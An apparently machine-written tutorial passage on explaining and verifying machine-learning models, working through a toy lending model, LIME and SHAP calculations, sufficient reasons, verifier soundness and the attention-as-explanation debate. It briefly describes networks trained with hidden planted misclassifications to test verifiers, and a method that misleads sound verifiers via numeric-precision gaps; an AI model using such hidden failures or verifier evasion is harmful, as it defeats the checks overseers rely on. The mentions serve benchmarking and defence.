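# Explaining an AI Output and Proving It Meets a Requirement: What Attention Maps, SHAP, Counterfactuals and Formal Verification Can Establish

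## What an explanation claims and what a proof claims

Post-hoc explanation and formal verification are two ways of producing evidence about a trained machine-learning model. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output given after the model has produced it, based on either a separate method or part of the model's own computation. Formal verification starts with a precise requirement and ends with either a proof that the model meets it for every input in a stated range or an input for which the model violates it. People use both kinds of evidence, often together, when arguing about whether to trust a model, but the two support quite different conclusions.

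The best-known explanation methods date from 2016 and 2017. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the real one's behaviour around a single input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature of an input a number meant to measure its contribution to the prediction, using a formula from cooperative game theory that three earlier methods had also used. Counterfactual explanations came out of a legal argument about the EU's data protection regulation. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people how their data would have had to differ for the decision to change. In its example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have been enough.

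Proving things about programs is much older. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small factorial routine always stops and returns the right number. For neural networks, the work picked up at about the same time as LIME. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, checked whether an image classifier's decision stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of one image. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver built for neural networks and tested it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Until shortly before, according to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), solver-based proofs had worked only for networks of fewer than ten neurons.

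### A lending model with eight possible applicants

A toy lending model makes the distinctions easier to see because it has only eight possible inputs, while real models have far too many to list. It takes three facts about an applicant, each coded 0 or 1: A for a steady income, B for collateral, and C for an open default (a debt the applicant failed to repay on time and still owes). The score is 2A + 2B − C − 1, and the model approves the loan if the score is above 0.

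| A (income) | B (collateral) | C (open default) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | decline |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | decline |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | decline |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | approve |

The lender also has a rule never to approve anyone with an open default, but the formula doesn't enforce it. A default subtracts one point while income and collateral add two each, so an applicant with all three, (1,1,1), scores 2 and gets the loan.

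The lender's rule is a *requirement* (verification papers mostly write "specification" or "property"), meaning a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Albarghouthi splits such statements into a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Here the precondition is C = 1 and the postcondition is a score of 0 or less. The set of inputs over which someone claims the requirement is the *input domain*, X. With f for the model and P for the condition, the claim has the form

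$$\forall x \in X:\; P(x, f(x))$$

or in words, "for all x in X, P holds of x and the model's output on x". A *counterexample* is an input in X for which P fails. The lending model has exactly one, (1,1,1).

### Five claims about the same model

All of the following concern the lending model, and they need different evidence.

1. *About one output.* The model gives (1,1,1) a score of 2 and approves. Anyone can settle this by running the model once.
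2. *About inputs near it.* Take away this applicant's income or collateral and the score falls to 0, so the model declines. Clear the default and it still approves. This takes three more runs, plus a decision that "near" means changing one feature at a time.
3. *About an average.* Over the eight inputs, weighted equally, the mean score is 0.5. That's true and it gives no hint of the broken rule.
4. *About a failure rate.* The model breaks the rule for one applicant in eight, if all eight combinations are equally common. If (1,1,1) turns up once in a thousand applications, the failure rate is one in a thousand, and the model hasn't changed at all.
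5. *About every input in the domain.* The model never approves an applicant with an open default. This is false.

It isn't always obvious which of these a method delivers. A SHAP value belongs to a single prediction, but it depends on the model's average output over other inputs. Lundberg and Lee define it as the change in the model's expected output when one fixes a feature's value, averaged over the possible orders of fixing the features.

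"Near this input" can also mean different things. LIME samples altered versions of the input, gives the closer ones more weight and fits a simple model that approximates the real one. The simple model can fit well overall and still be wrong about a particular neighbour. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a good local fit doesn't carry over to the whole model, since features that matter globally may not matter around a given input, and vice versa. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard robustness requirement, which is that for every x that differs from a given input x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate, the correct class scores higher than every other class. This requirement also concerns the neighbourhood of one input, but it covers *every* input in that neighbourhood, so it has the full "for all x in X" form, with a small X.

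### One failure refutes, and passes don't add up to a proof

A single counterexample refutes a claim about every input. Running the lending model on (1,1,1) shows that it breaks the lender's rule, so the claim that the model respects the rule is false, even if it follows the rule for every other applicant.

Passing tests on all eight possible inputs prove that the requirement holds, but passing tests on only some of them do not. If five inputs are drawn at random with replacement, the chance of missing (1,1,1) is (7/8)⁵, about 51%. If one applicant in a thousand has all three features, a test on a thousand random applicants finds no failures about 37% of the time. Such a result can't show that failures never happen, but it does support a claim about how often they happen. If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, a thousand random draws would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

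When an input can take any value on a continuous scale, no one can test every value. Albarghouthi gives the example of a function that adds 1 to its input, with the requirement that the result is at most 1 for every x up to 0.1. Every x of 0 or below passes, but any x above 0 fails (x = 0.1 gives 1.1). Random tests drawn uniformly between −1000 and 0.1 will hit a failing value about once in ten thousand draws. Any finite set of test points leaves gaps, and passing those tests can't rule out a failure in a gap unless we also know how the function behaves between the points. A verifier works this out from the model's formula, so it can cover infinitely many inputs without running them.

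The gaps in real data can be large. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, trained on 7,291 sites from Christchurch. One requirement was that the model shouldn't predict sliding at a site more than 2.5 km from the nearest free face (a riverbank, for instance) when the shaking is below 0.35 g. Only four training sites meet both conditions, so accuracy on the data is almost no evidence that a model satisfies the requirement. A boosted-tree model with 82.5% accuracy violated this requirement and the three others Kumar checked. For each one, the solver (a program that decides whether a formula can be true) found a specific input on which the model failed.

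A determined search often does better than random testing, but finding no counterexample still doesn't prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while behaving well elsewhere as far as possible, then discarded every planted failure that a strong attack could find. That left 206 known counterexamples that the usual attacks missed.

### Sufficient reasons

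Some explanations are themselves universal claims. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features that, held at their present values, guarantees the output whatever the other features are. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), A = B = 1 is a sufficient reason for the approval. With A and B held at 1, the score is 2 + 2 − C − 1 = 3 − C, which is 3 or 2, so the model approves whatever C is.

Neither feature can be dropped. If only B = 1 stays fixed, the applicant could be (0,1,1), whom the model declines, and by symmetry fixing only A = 1 is not enough either. A sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped is called an *abductive explanation*. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, call an explanation "weak" when it may still contain superfluous features. By that definition, the complete list of an applicant's features is always a weak explanation,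 though not a very helpful one. One decision can also have several minimal reasons. For (1,1,0), the applicant with income and collateral and no default, any two of the three features are enough.

Formally, if v is the input and S the set of features that one holds fixed, the claim is

$$\forall x \in X:\; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \Rightarrow f(x) = f(v)$$

with f(x) here standing for the decision and not the score. It is an explanation of one output and it has the same logical shape as the lender's rule, so it fails in the same way, by counterexample.

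An explanation without this property can apply equally to cases with opposite outcomes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an invented example of two friends who apply to the same bank. The bank rejects one because of an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50K and 70K, and accepts the other for exactly the same reasons. Similarly, in the lending model, "collateral and an open default" describes both (1,1,1), an applicant the model approves, and (0,1,1), one it declines. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that the actual frequency of such cases reached 99.7% for some datasets and models.

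Sampling doesn't fix this reliably. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared proven sufficient reasons with the output of Anchors and SIS, two widely used methods that look for sufficient sets by sampling the remaining features. At most a quarter of the explanations from Anchors and SIS were sufficient. Kumar writes that post-hoc methods can suggest a failure but can't certify that there is none. That seems right for LIME and SHAP. A proven sufficient reason is a partial exception, because it certifies something about every input that shares the fixed features.

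### Soundness, completeness and faithfulness

*Soundness* and *completeness* are independent properties of a verifier, the program that checks whether a system meets a requirement. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, and a complete one settles every claim, given enough time. A program that returns "unknown" for every claim is sound but useless, because it never certifies anything.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists the possible results as "holds", "violated" and "unknown". For a verifier that is sound but incomplete, "unknown" is an ordinary result. Many fast verifiers compute limits that certainly contain the network's true outputs but may be wider than necessary. *FAME* (2026) explains that such limits can be too loose to prove a true claim. Someone who reads "unknown" as a mild form of "violated" will therefore reject good models.

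A verifier that is sound in theory can also have bugs in its code. When Zhou and colleagues ran leading verifiers on their planted counterexamples, they found real bugs in three of them, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Earlier, in the field's 2023 competition, Marabou's team reported 100% success on a set of image models, but the result later proved unsound because of trouble with an external solver. The model in the proof can also differ from the model in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits the difference between a network in full numerical precision and the same network as deployed, and reports that this misleads every sound verifier its authors know of.

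*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. The usual contrast is with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose the lender tells applicant (1,1,1) that the loan was approved because the default was an old one. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, since the model has no input for the age of a default. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to weigh a prediction of reoffending.

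User studies can't detect when an explanation misrepresents how a model reached its output. "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" illustrates this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because they would distrust answers with silly-looking explanations, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

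Unlike soundness, faithfulness has no agreed definition. Jacovi and Goldberg note that one bad case shows that a method isn't strictly faithful, whereas proving that it is might require covering the entire input space. They prefer to grade faithfulness by degree rather than treat it as yes or no. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out that existing tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a method can pass some and fail others. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 23.5% said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. They also call an explanation "complete" when it covers enough of the model's behaviour for the purpose at hand, which doesn't require a verifier to have proved or disproved anything.

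### A correct description of an unacceptable model

"Income and collateral guarantee this approval" is a faithful and provable explanation of the model's output for (1,1,1). The approval still breaks the lender's rule, because the fault is in the model rather than the explanation.

Explanations are often useful because they reveal a model's flaws rather than make it look reasonable. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

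A proof that a model meets a requirement is likewise evidence only about that requirement. Kumar says that satisfying his four requirements doesn't make a model correct in all respects. Nobody can write down everything they want from a model, and Albarghouthi thinks choosing the requirements is harder than verifying them. For example, a model that declines all eight applicants meets the lender's rule.

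## What an attention map shows

An attention map takes less computation than almost any other explanation of a language model's output. The model already computes attention weights to produce each output, so making the map only requires reading those weights and shading each word to match. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) needed about 0.3 seconds per movie review with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 45 seconds for a method that blanks out tokens and reruns the model. The weights are also exact, because they are the ones the model used. Since 2019, researchers have argued about whether a large weight on a word means that the output depended on that word.

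### Queries, keys, values and weights

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector, a list of numbers. An *attention head* multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value* for that token. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query q with the key k of every token t. This gives each token a score, which is higher the better its key matches the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights α that add up to 1, and the head's output is the sum of the values v, each multiplied by its weight:

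$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here d is the length of the key vectors. An attention map shows the weights and leaves out the values.

Suppose a lender uses a model like this to read a three-word application, "salaried homeowner defaulted", and approves it if the output is above 0.5. For simplicity, let each value be a single number: 0.8 for "salaried", 0.8 for "homeowner" and 0.2 for "defaulted". If the scores are 1.95, 0 and 0.69, their exponentials are about 7, 1 and 2, so the weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The output is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the lender approves the application. The map shows "salaried" in the darkest shade.

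Swapping the first two scores changes the weights to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and makes "homeowner" the darkest word, but the output is still 0.68. Any set of weights with 0.2 on "defaulted" gives the same output, because the output equals 0.8 − 0.6w, where w is the weight on "defaulted". We therefore can't tell from the output which map produced it.

A lighter word can also affect the output more than the darkest one. With the first set of weights, a small increase in a token's score changes the output at the rate α(v − 0.68), which is 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084 for "salaried" and 0.2 × (−0.48) = −0.096 for "defaulted". "Defaulted" has less than a third of the weight of "salaried", but its effect is slightly larger and in the opposite direction. The map doesn't show the size or direction of these effects.

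### Choosing which weights to draw

Real models have many layers, each with many heads. The small GPT-2 has 144 heads and LLaMA-3.2-3B has 672, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026). For a text of T tokens, each head produces a T × T table of weights, and whoever draws the map has to reduce all these tables to one shade per word.

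To make an attention map for a classifier such as BERT, people usually take the row of weights for a special token that the model uses to summarise the text, but they still have to pick a layer and combine the heads. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) found that averaging over the heads and taking their maximum can give very different maps. Both versions gave "popular" the most weight in their example of a short review, while LIME and several gradient methods all ranked some other word first. Huang and Chan used only the last layer, and Dangal and Shakya averaged over every layer and head, so "the attention map" of an output can mean different things in different papers.

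Averages can also reflect patterns that have little to do with the text. Dangal and Shakya measured how average weight changes with the distance between tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it fell steadily, then jumped at exactly 100 tokens to 3.7 times its value at five tokens. At that distance their sampling had landed on the start of the text, and many models put a lot of weight on the first few tokens whatever those tokens mean (an "attention sink"). They left that distance out of their analysis. Someone who shades words by average weight may well find the first word dark in many maps.

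Stacking layers causes a further difficulty. By the upper layers, the vector at a word's position contains information from other words as well, so weight on the position isn't weight on the word alone. *Attention rollout*, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace the weight back to the original words. It averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix A, then averages A with the identity matrix I, because each layer also passes every vector along unchanged beside the attention step. Multiplying the layers together gives the rollout R:

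$$R = \bar{A}_L \bar{A}_{L-1} \cdots \bar{A}_1, \qquad \bar{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)$$

For example, suppose the word x puts all its weight on the word y in the first of two layers, and the summary token puts all its weight on x in the second. A map of the second layer shows only x. Rollout also shows y, because it gives half the weight to the summary token itself and a quarter each to x and y. But the equal split between A and I is an assumption, and rollout still leaves out the values. The two maps of the loan application would still differ after rollout, even though the output is the same.

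### The case against attention as explanation

The dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which mostly studied an older kind of model, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions (BiLSTMs), with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging movie reviews, sorting news articles, spotting diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a passage. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

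Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient (how fast the output changes when the input word changes), then measured how well the rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and around 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDB movie reviews, the average τ was 0.37 for the recurrent model and about 0.65 for a simpler one that processes each word separately before averaging. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the recurrent model averaged only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes, against about 0.65 for the simpler model. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weaker agreement, since each of its hidden states can carry information from every word in the text.

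The gradient calculation behind these figures held the attention weights fixed, so it missed any effect a word has by shifting those weights. Deleting words one at a time captures that effect, and it agreed with attention even less on IMDB (0.30). A long review also contains many irrelevant words whose ranks are mostly noise, which can lower the agreement with attention. Jain and Wallace accept this, but the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was generally much higher. They leave open the possibility that attention identifies the top few words correctly.

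In their permutation test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, left the rest of the model unchanged and recorded the median change in the prediction. The loan application's weights can be arranged in six ways. Two give a prediction of 0.68, two give 0.74 and two give 0.38, so the median change is 0.06. For a negative movie review in which "waste" stood out on the map, the median change was only 0.006. Across the datasets, many texts had one heavily weighted word and a prediction that hardly changed after shuffling.

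They then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69, and many results came close to the maximum. In the "waste" review, the search shifted the emphasis to "was" and left the prediction at 0.01.

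Changing the attention weights did change the prediction in one case, when the model recognised diabetes in a discharge summary, probably because a few words are near-certain signs of the disease. Jain and Wallace still conclude that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations, but they grant that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights their search found.

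### "An explanation", not "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) develop this last point in *Attention is not not Explanation*. The search chose new weights separately for each text, without using the trained layers that normally compute them, so nobody had shown that any model would produce those weights. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a two-way classifier combines them into a single number, so it is not surprising that other weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter did, however, find the correlation results convincing.

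Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to the inference. They say people offer attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. This is partly fair, since there can be several true reasons for approving an applicant, each sufficient on its own. But someone can check each of those reasons on other inputs, whereas a map gives them nothing to check until its user says what the weights mean. If the weights mean that the dark words were responsible for the output, two maps with different dark words are competing explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense on this stricter reading.

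Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own tests on the two-way classification tasks. They first forced all attention weights to be equal, to see whether the model needed attention. This made almost no difference on 20 Newsgroups or AG News (the AG News score fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so they dropped both datasets, because a map can't explain much if the model does about as well without learned attention weights. They also trained the same model from eight different random starting points. The maps for discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis varied widely between runs, so the differences Jain and Wallace found there are less striking.

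Next they trained a new adversary, a complete model whose predictions should match the original's while its attention weights differ as much as possible on all texts at once. The training loss for each text was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the difference between the two models' predictions, KL is a measure of the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the second counts. This worked, though less dramatically than the search on single texts. On IMDB, an adversary with clearly different weights (an average divergence of 0.405) scored 0.906, and the original scored 0.902.

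In the remaining test, they imposed one model's attention weights on a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. SST is a set of sentences from movie reviews.

| Dataset | Original model | Original, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, its own weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
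|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights performed better than those the simple network learned itself on all four datasets. The adversary's weights did much worse, except on anemia, where they were closer to the original's. So trained attention contains information about which words are useful for the task.

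That doesn't quite show which words the original model relied on, since a handwritten list of positive and negative words might also help the simple network without telling us anything about the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say the weights encode a kind of importance that doesn't depend on the model. The adversary doesn't prove Jain and Wallace right either, because it is a different model, and two models can reach the same prediction by relying on different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

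### Transformers and larger language models

Lopardo and colleagues approached the question with algebra. They took a transformer with one layer and worked out exactly how its gradient relates to its attention weights. With a single head, the gradient of the output f with respect to a token's vector e is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[\, W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^\top q \right]$$

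where the matrices W_v and W_k produce the values and keys, and W_ℓ is the final layer. The first part is the effect of changing the token's value. The second is the effect of changing its key, and so its weight, and it contains the same "value minus output" term as the loan example. Both parts are multiplied by the attention weight, which explains why attention and gradients agree to some extent. Everything else in the formula, including whether the word counts for or against the prediction, is missing from the map. If the final layer cancels a token's value, the token adds nothing to the output however dark it looks.

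LIME's coefficients also depend on both values and weights in this model, and Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradients reveal more than attention alone. But their model omits most of the complexity of a modern transformer, and they warn that the link between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models.

Experiments on BERT are consistent with the algebra. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) masked the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Attention alone did notably worse than SHAP. Multiplying the summary token's attention weights by their gradients, with negative gradients set to zero, brought the results close to SHAP's. This method requires one forward and one backward pass through the model.

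The results are less clear-cut for larger models that generate text. Huang and Chan tested explanations of Llama and Mistral models by blanking out tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on each token's importance score. If an explanation is good, the output should stay the same in the test that tends to keep high-scoring tokens and change a lot in the test that tends to remove them.

In an earlier version of these tests, a method that gave high scores across the board kept more words and did better for that reason alone. On IMDB, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17, and random scores beat attention on the first test by 0.132 to 0.052. To correct this, Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. Their averages over five datasets are below, and higher is better.

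| Model | Test | Random scores | Last-layer attention | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Keep important tokens | 0.427 | 0.493 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Remove important tokens | 0.779 | 0.768 | 0.919 |
| Mistral 7B | Keep important tokens | 0.365 | 0.461 | 0.467 |
| Mistral 7B | Remove important tokens | 0.499 | 0.507 | 0.520 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Keep important tokens | 0.510 | 0.619 | 0.619 (attention) |
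| Llama 3.1 70B | Remove important tokens | 0.377 | 0.416 | 0.420 |

Attention did about as well as random scores at finding the words whose removal matters in the two smaller models, but came first and second in the largest. It's hard to draw a general conclusion from these results. The best method in all three removal tests was Huang and Chan's own, which combines attention with gradients. They chose how many layers it uses based on its results on each dataset, an advantage that last-layer attention didn't have. In another test on the smaller models, they kept the attention weights at their original values while blanking out words. Several methods then consistently beat attention, and Huang and Chan conclude that some words with large weights have little effect on the output.

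An outsider can't do any of this, including drawing an attention map, if the provider doesn't release the model's weights. Huang and Chan note that their method works only on open models for this reason.

### Changing the attention itself

These tests mostly change the words and measure the output. Dangal and Shakya changed the attention directly in four small models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1B and 3B versions of LLaMA 3.2. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer. They hypothesized that these tokens pass context along a sentence, so more attention to them should help. The strongest setting raised the average attention weight on these tokens by 16 to 24%.

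It helped very little. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement. OPT gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger LLaMA got worse by as much as 5 points. But inserting new commas between clauses reduced the damage to predictions in some of these models. Dangal and Shakya infer that such tokens matter much more because of what the model computes at their positions than because of the attention they receive.

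This evidence is limited. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, although many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. The LLaMA results come from two random seeds each, and the 5-point loss occurred at a far weaker setting than the one at which they checked the weights. They report the outcome in points of "degradation", which they formally define only as the fall in attention with distance, so it's unclear how much the models' predictions changed. They raised the weights in every head at once, which may help some heads and hurt others, and did not test heads separately.

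One of Dangal and Shakya's supporting arguments seems to be mistaken. They asked OPT and the smaller LLaMA to recall a name from earlier in a text and counted how often the right name outranked three wrong ones. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT scored 84% and LLaMA 58.5%. They say the fall in attention would predict the opposite, but attention falls more steeply in LLaMA, so it would predict LLaMA's lower score. A better argument for their view is that both models scored about 36% at 10 tokens and improved with distance, while attention fell. But the longer texts also put more space between the names, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

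### From a map to a test

An attention map can suggest which parts of the input to test. If a model puts most of its attention weight on one word in a discharge summary, or on a page header, it makes sense to check whether the output depends on that text.

To test whether the output depends on a word, an evaluator can delete or replace the word and rerun the whole model. To test a claim about one head's attention to that word, the evaluator can set that weight to zero, rescale the head's other weights so that they add up to 1, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In both cases, making the same change to words with little weight provides a useful comparison, because any damage to an input can shift the output. Replacing a word with a plausible alternative is often safer than deleting it, because blanked-out text is unlike the model's usual input.

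In the loan example, such a test distinguishes two maps that give the same output. Removing "salaried" under the first set of weights turns the remaining 0.1 and 0.2 into 1/3 and 2/3, so the output drops to 0.40 and the model declines. Under the second set, removing "salaried" gives 0.67, and the model still approves. These results assume that the other words keep their scores and values. In a deep model they usually won't, so the only way to find out what the removal does is to run the model without the word.

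Even a map that passes every test of this kind can't certify that a model meets a requirement. The lender's rule, for example, is never to approve anyone with an open default. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, "defaulted" is the darkest word on the map, but the output is 0.56 and the model approves. With these values, the model follows the rule only if the weight on "defaulted" is at least 0.5. The lender would need to know that this holds for every application that mentions a default, and a map covers only one. It may be possible to prove a limit on the weights for all inputs from the model's formula, but that would be formal verification, and the proof wouldn't use the map.

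## How LIME and SHAP produce their numbers

Deleting a word and rerunning the model tests one word at a time. LIME and SHAP automate this kind of test. They alter the input in many ways, run the model on each version and reduce the results to one number per feature, called a *feature attribution*. In their general form, both use only the model's outputs and don't require access to its weights. The toy lending model is small enough to calculate these numbers by hand. For the applicant (1,1,1), whom the model approves despite an open default, two SHAP calculations and one in the style of LIME give three sets of numbers that differ but are all correct.

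### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

LIME takes five steps.

1. Describe the input x as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. Ribeiro and colleagues use words for text and patches of similar pixels for images.
2. Make altered versions z of the input by keeping a random selection of the parts. The number of parts to keep is also random. An absent word disappears and an absent patch turns grey.
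3. Run the model on every z and record its output f(z), which can be the probability of a class or a plain yes or no.
4. Give each version a weight that falls with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). The *kernel width* σ sets how fast the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear function g to the recorded outputs, using these weights and at most K features. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

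In one formula, with z′ for the list of 1s and 0s that describes z, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The penalty Ω(g) is infinite if g has more than K non-zero coefficients and zero otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly takes too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

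For the applicant (1,1,1), switching a feature off means setting it to 0, so the possible altered versions are simply the rows of the lending table. Suppose we use each of the eight rows once, with equal weights and no limit on the number of features. Because the rows are balanced, each coefficient is a difference between two approval rates. The model approves three of the four applicants with an income and one of the four without, so the coefficient for income is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Collateral also gets 1/2. For the default it is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. The fitted function is

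$$g = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B - \tfrac12 C$$

For (1,1,1) it gives 0.75, while the decision is 1. It is off by 1/4 on every row, so its total squared error is 8 × 1/16 = 0.5. The total squared deviation of the decisions from their mean is 8 × 1/4 = 2, so R² = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure the fit on the same samples and show it to the user. A poor fit may mean that no linear function describes the model well, even near this input. The choice of parts can also be the problem. In their example, no list of present and absent patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro".

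### SHAP: an average over subsets

SHAP starts with a *value function* v(S), the model's average output when the features in the subset S keep the applicant's values and the others take values from the background data. With all eight possible applicants as background, the value of {A} for the decision is 3/4, the approval rate among applicants with an income. SHAP calculates the values of the other subsets in the same way.

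| Features held at 1 | Average score | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| A | 1.5 | 3/4 |
| B | 1.5 | 3/4 |
| C | 0 | 1/4 |
| A, B | 2.5 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 1/2 |
| B, C | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 |

The SHAP value of feature i is a weighted average of the change in v when i joins a subset of the other features. With N for the set of all n features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

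The weights give every subset size the same total and divide it equally among the subsets of that size. With three features, the empty set and the set of both other features get 1/3 each, and the two single-feature sets get 1/6 each. For the decision, income and the default come to

$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\big(\tfrac34-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac16\big(1-\tfrac34\big) + \tfrac16\big(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\big) + \tfrac13\big(1-\tfrac12\big) = \tfrac13$$

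$$\phi_C = \tfrac13\big(\tfrac14-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac16\big(\tfrac12-\tfrac34\big) + \tfrac16\big(\tfrac12-\tfrac34\big) + \tfrac13(1-1) = -\tfrac16$$

Collateral gets the same value as income. The base of 1/2 and the three values add up to the decision: 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6 = 1.

SHAP values for the score are easier to calculate, because adding income to any subset raises the average score by exactly 1. The values are (1, 1, −0.5), and adding them to the average score of 0.5 gives the applicant's score of 2. For any linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which for income is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Lundberg and Lee also give this formula, but they use the model's constant term as the base. The base has to be the average score, because the lending model's constant of −1 would give a total of 0.5 instead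 of 2.

Four properties, or axioms, single out the Shapley formula:

- *Efficiency*: the attributions sum to the output minus the base, f(x) − v(∅).
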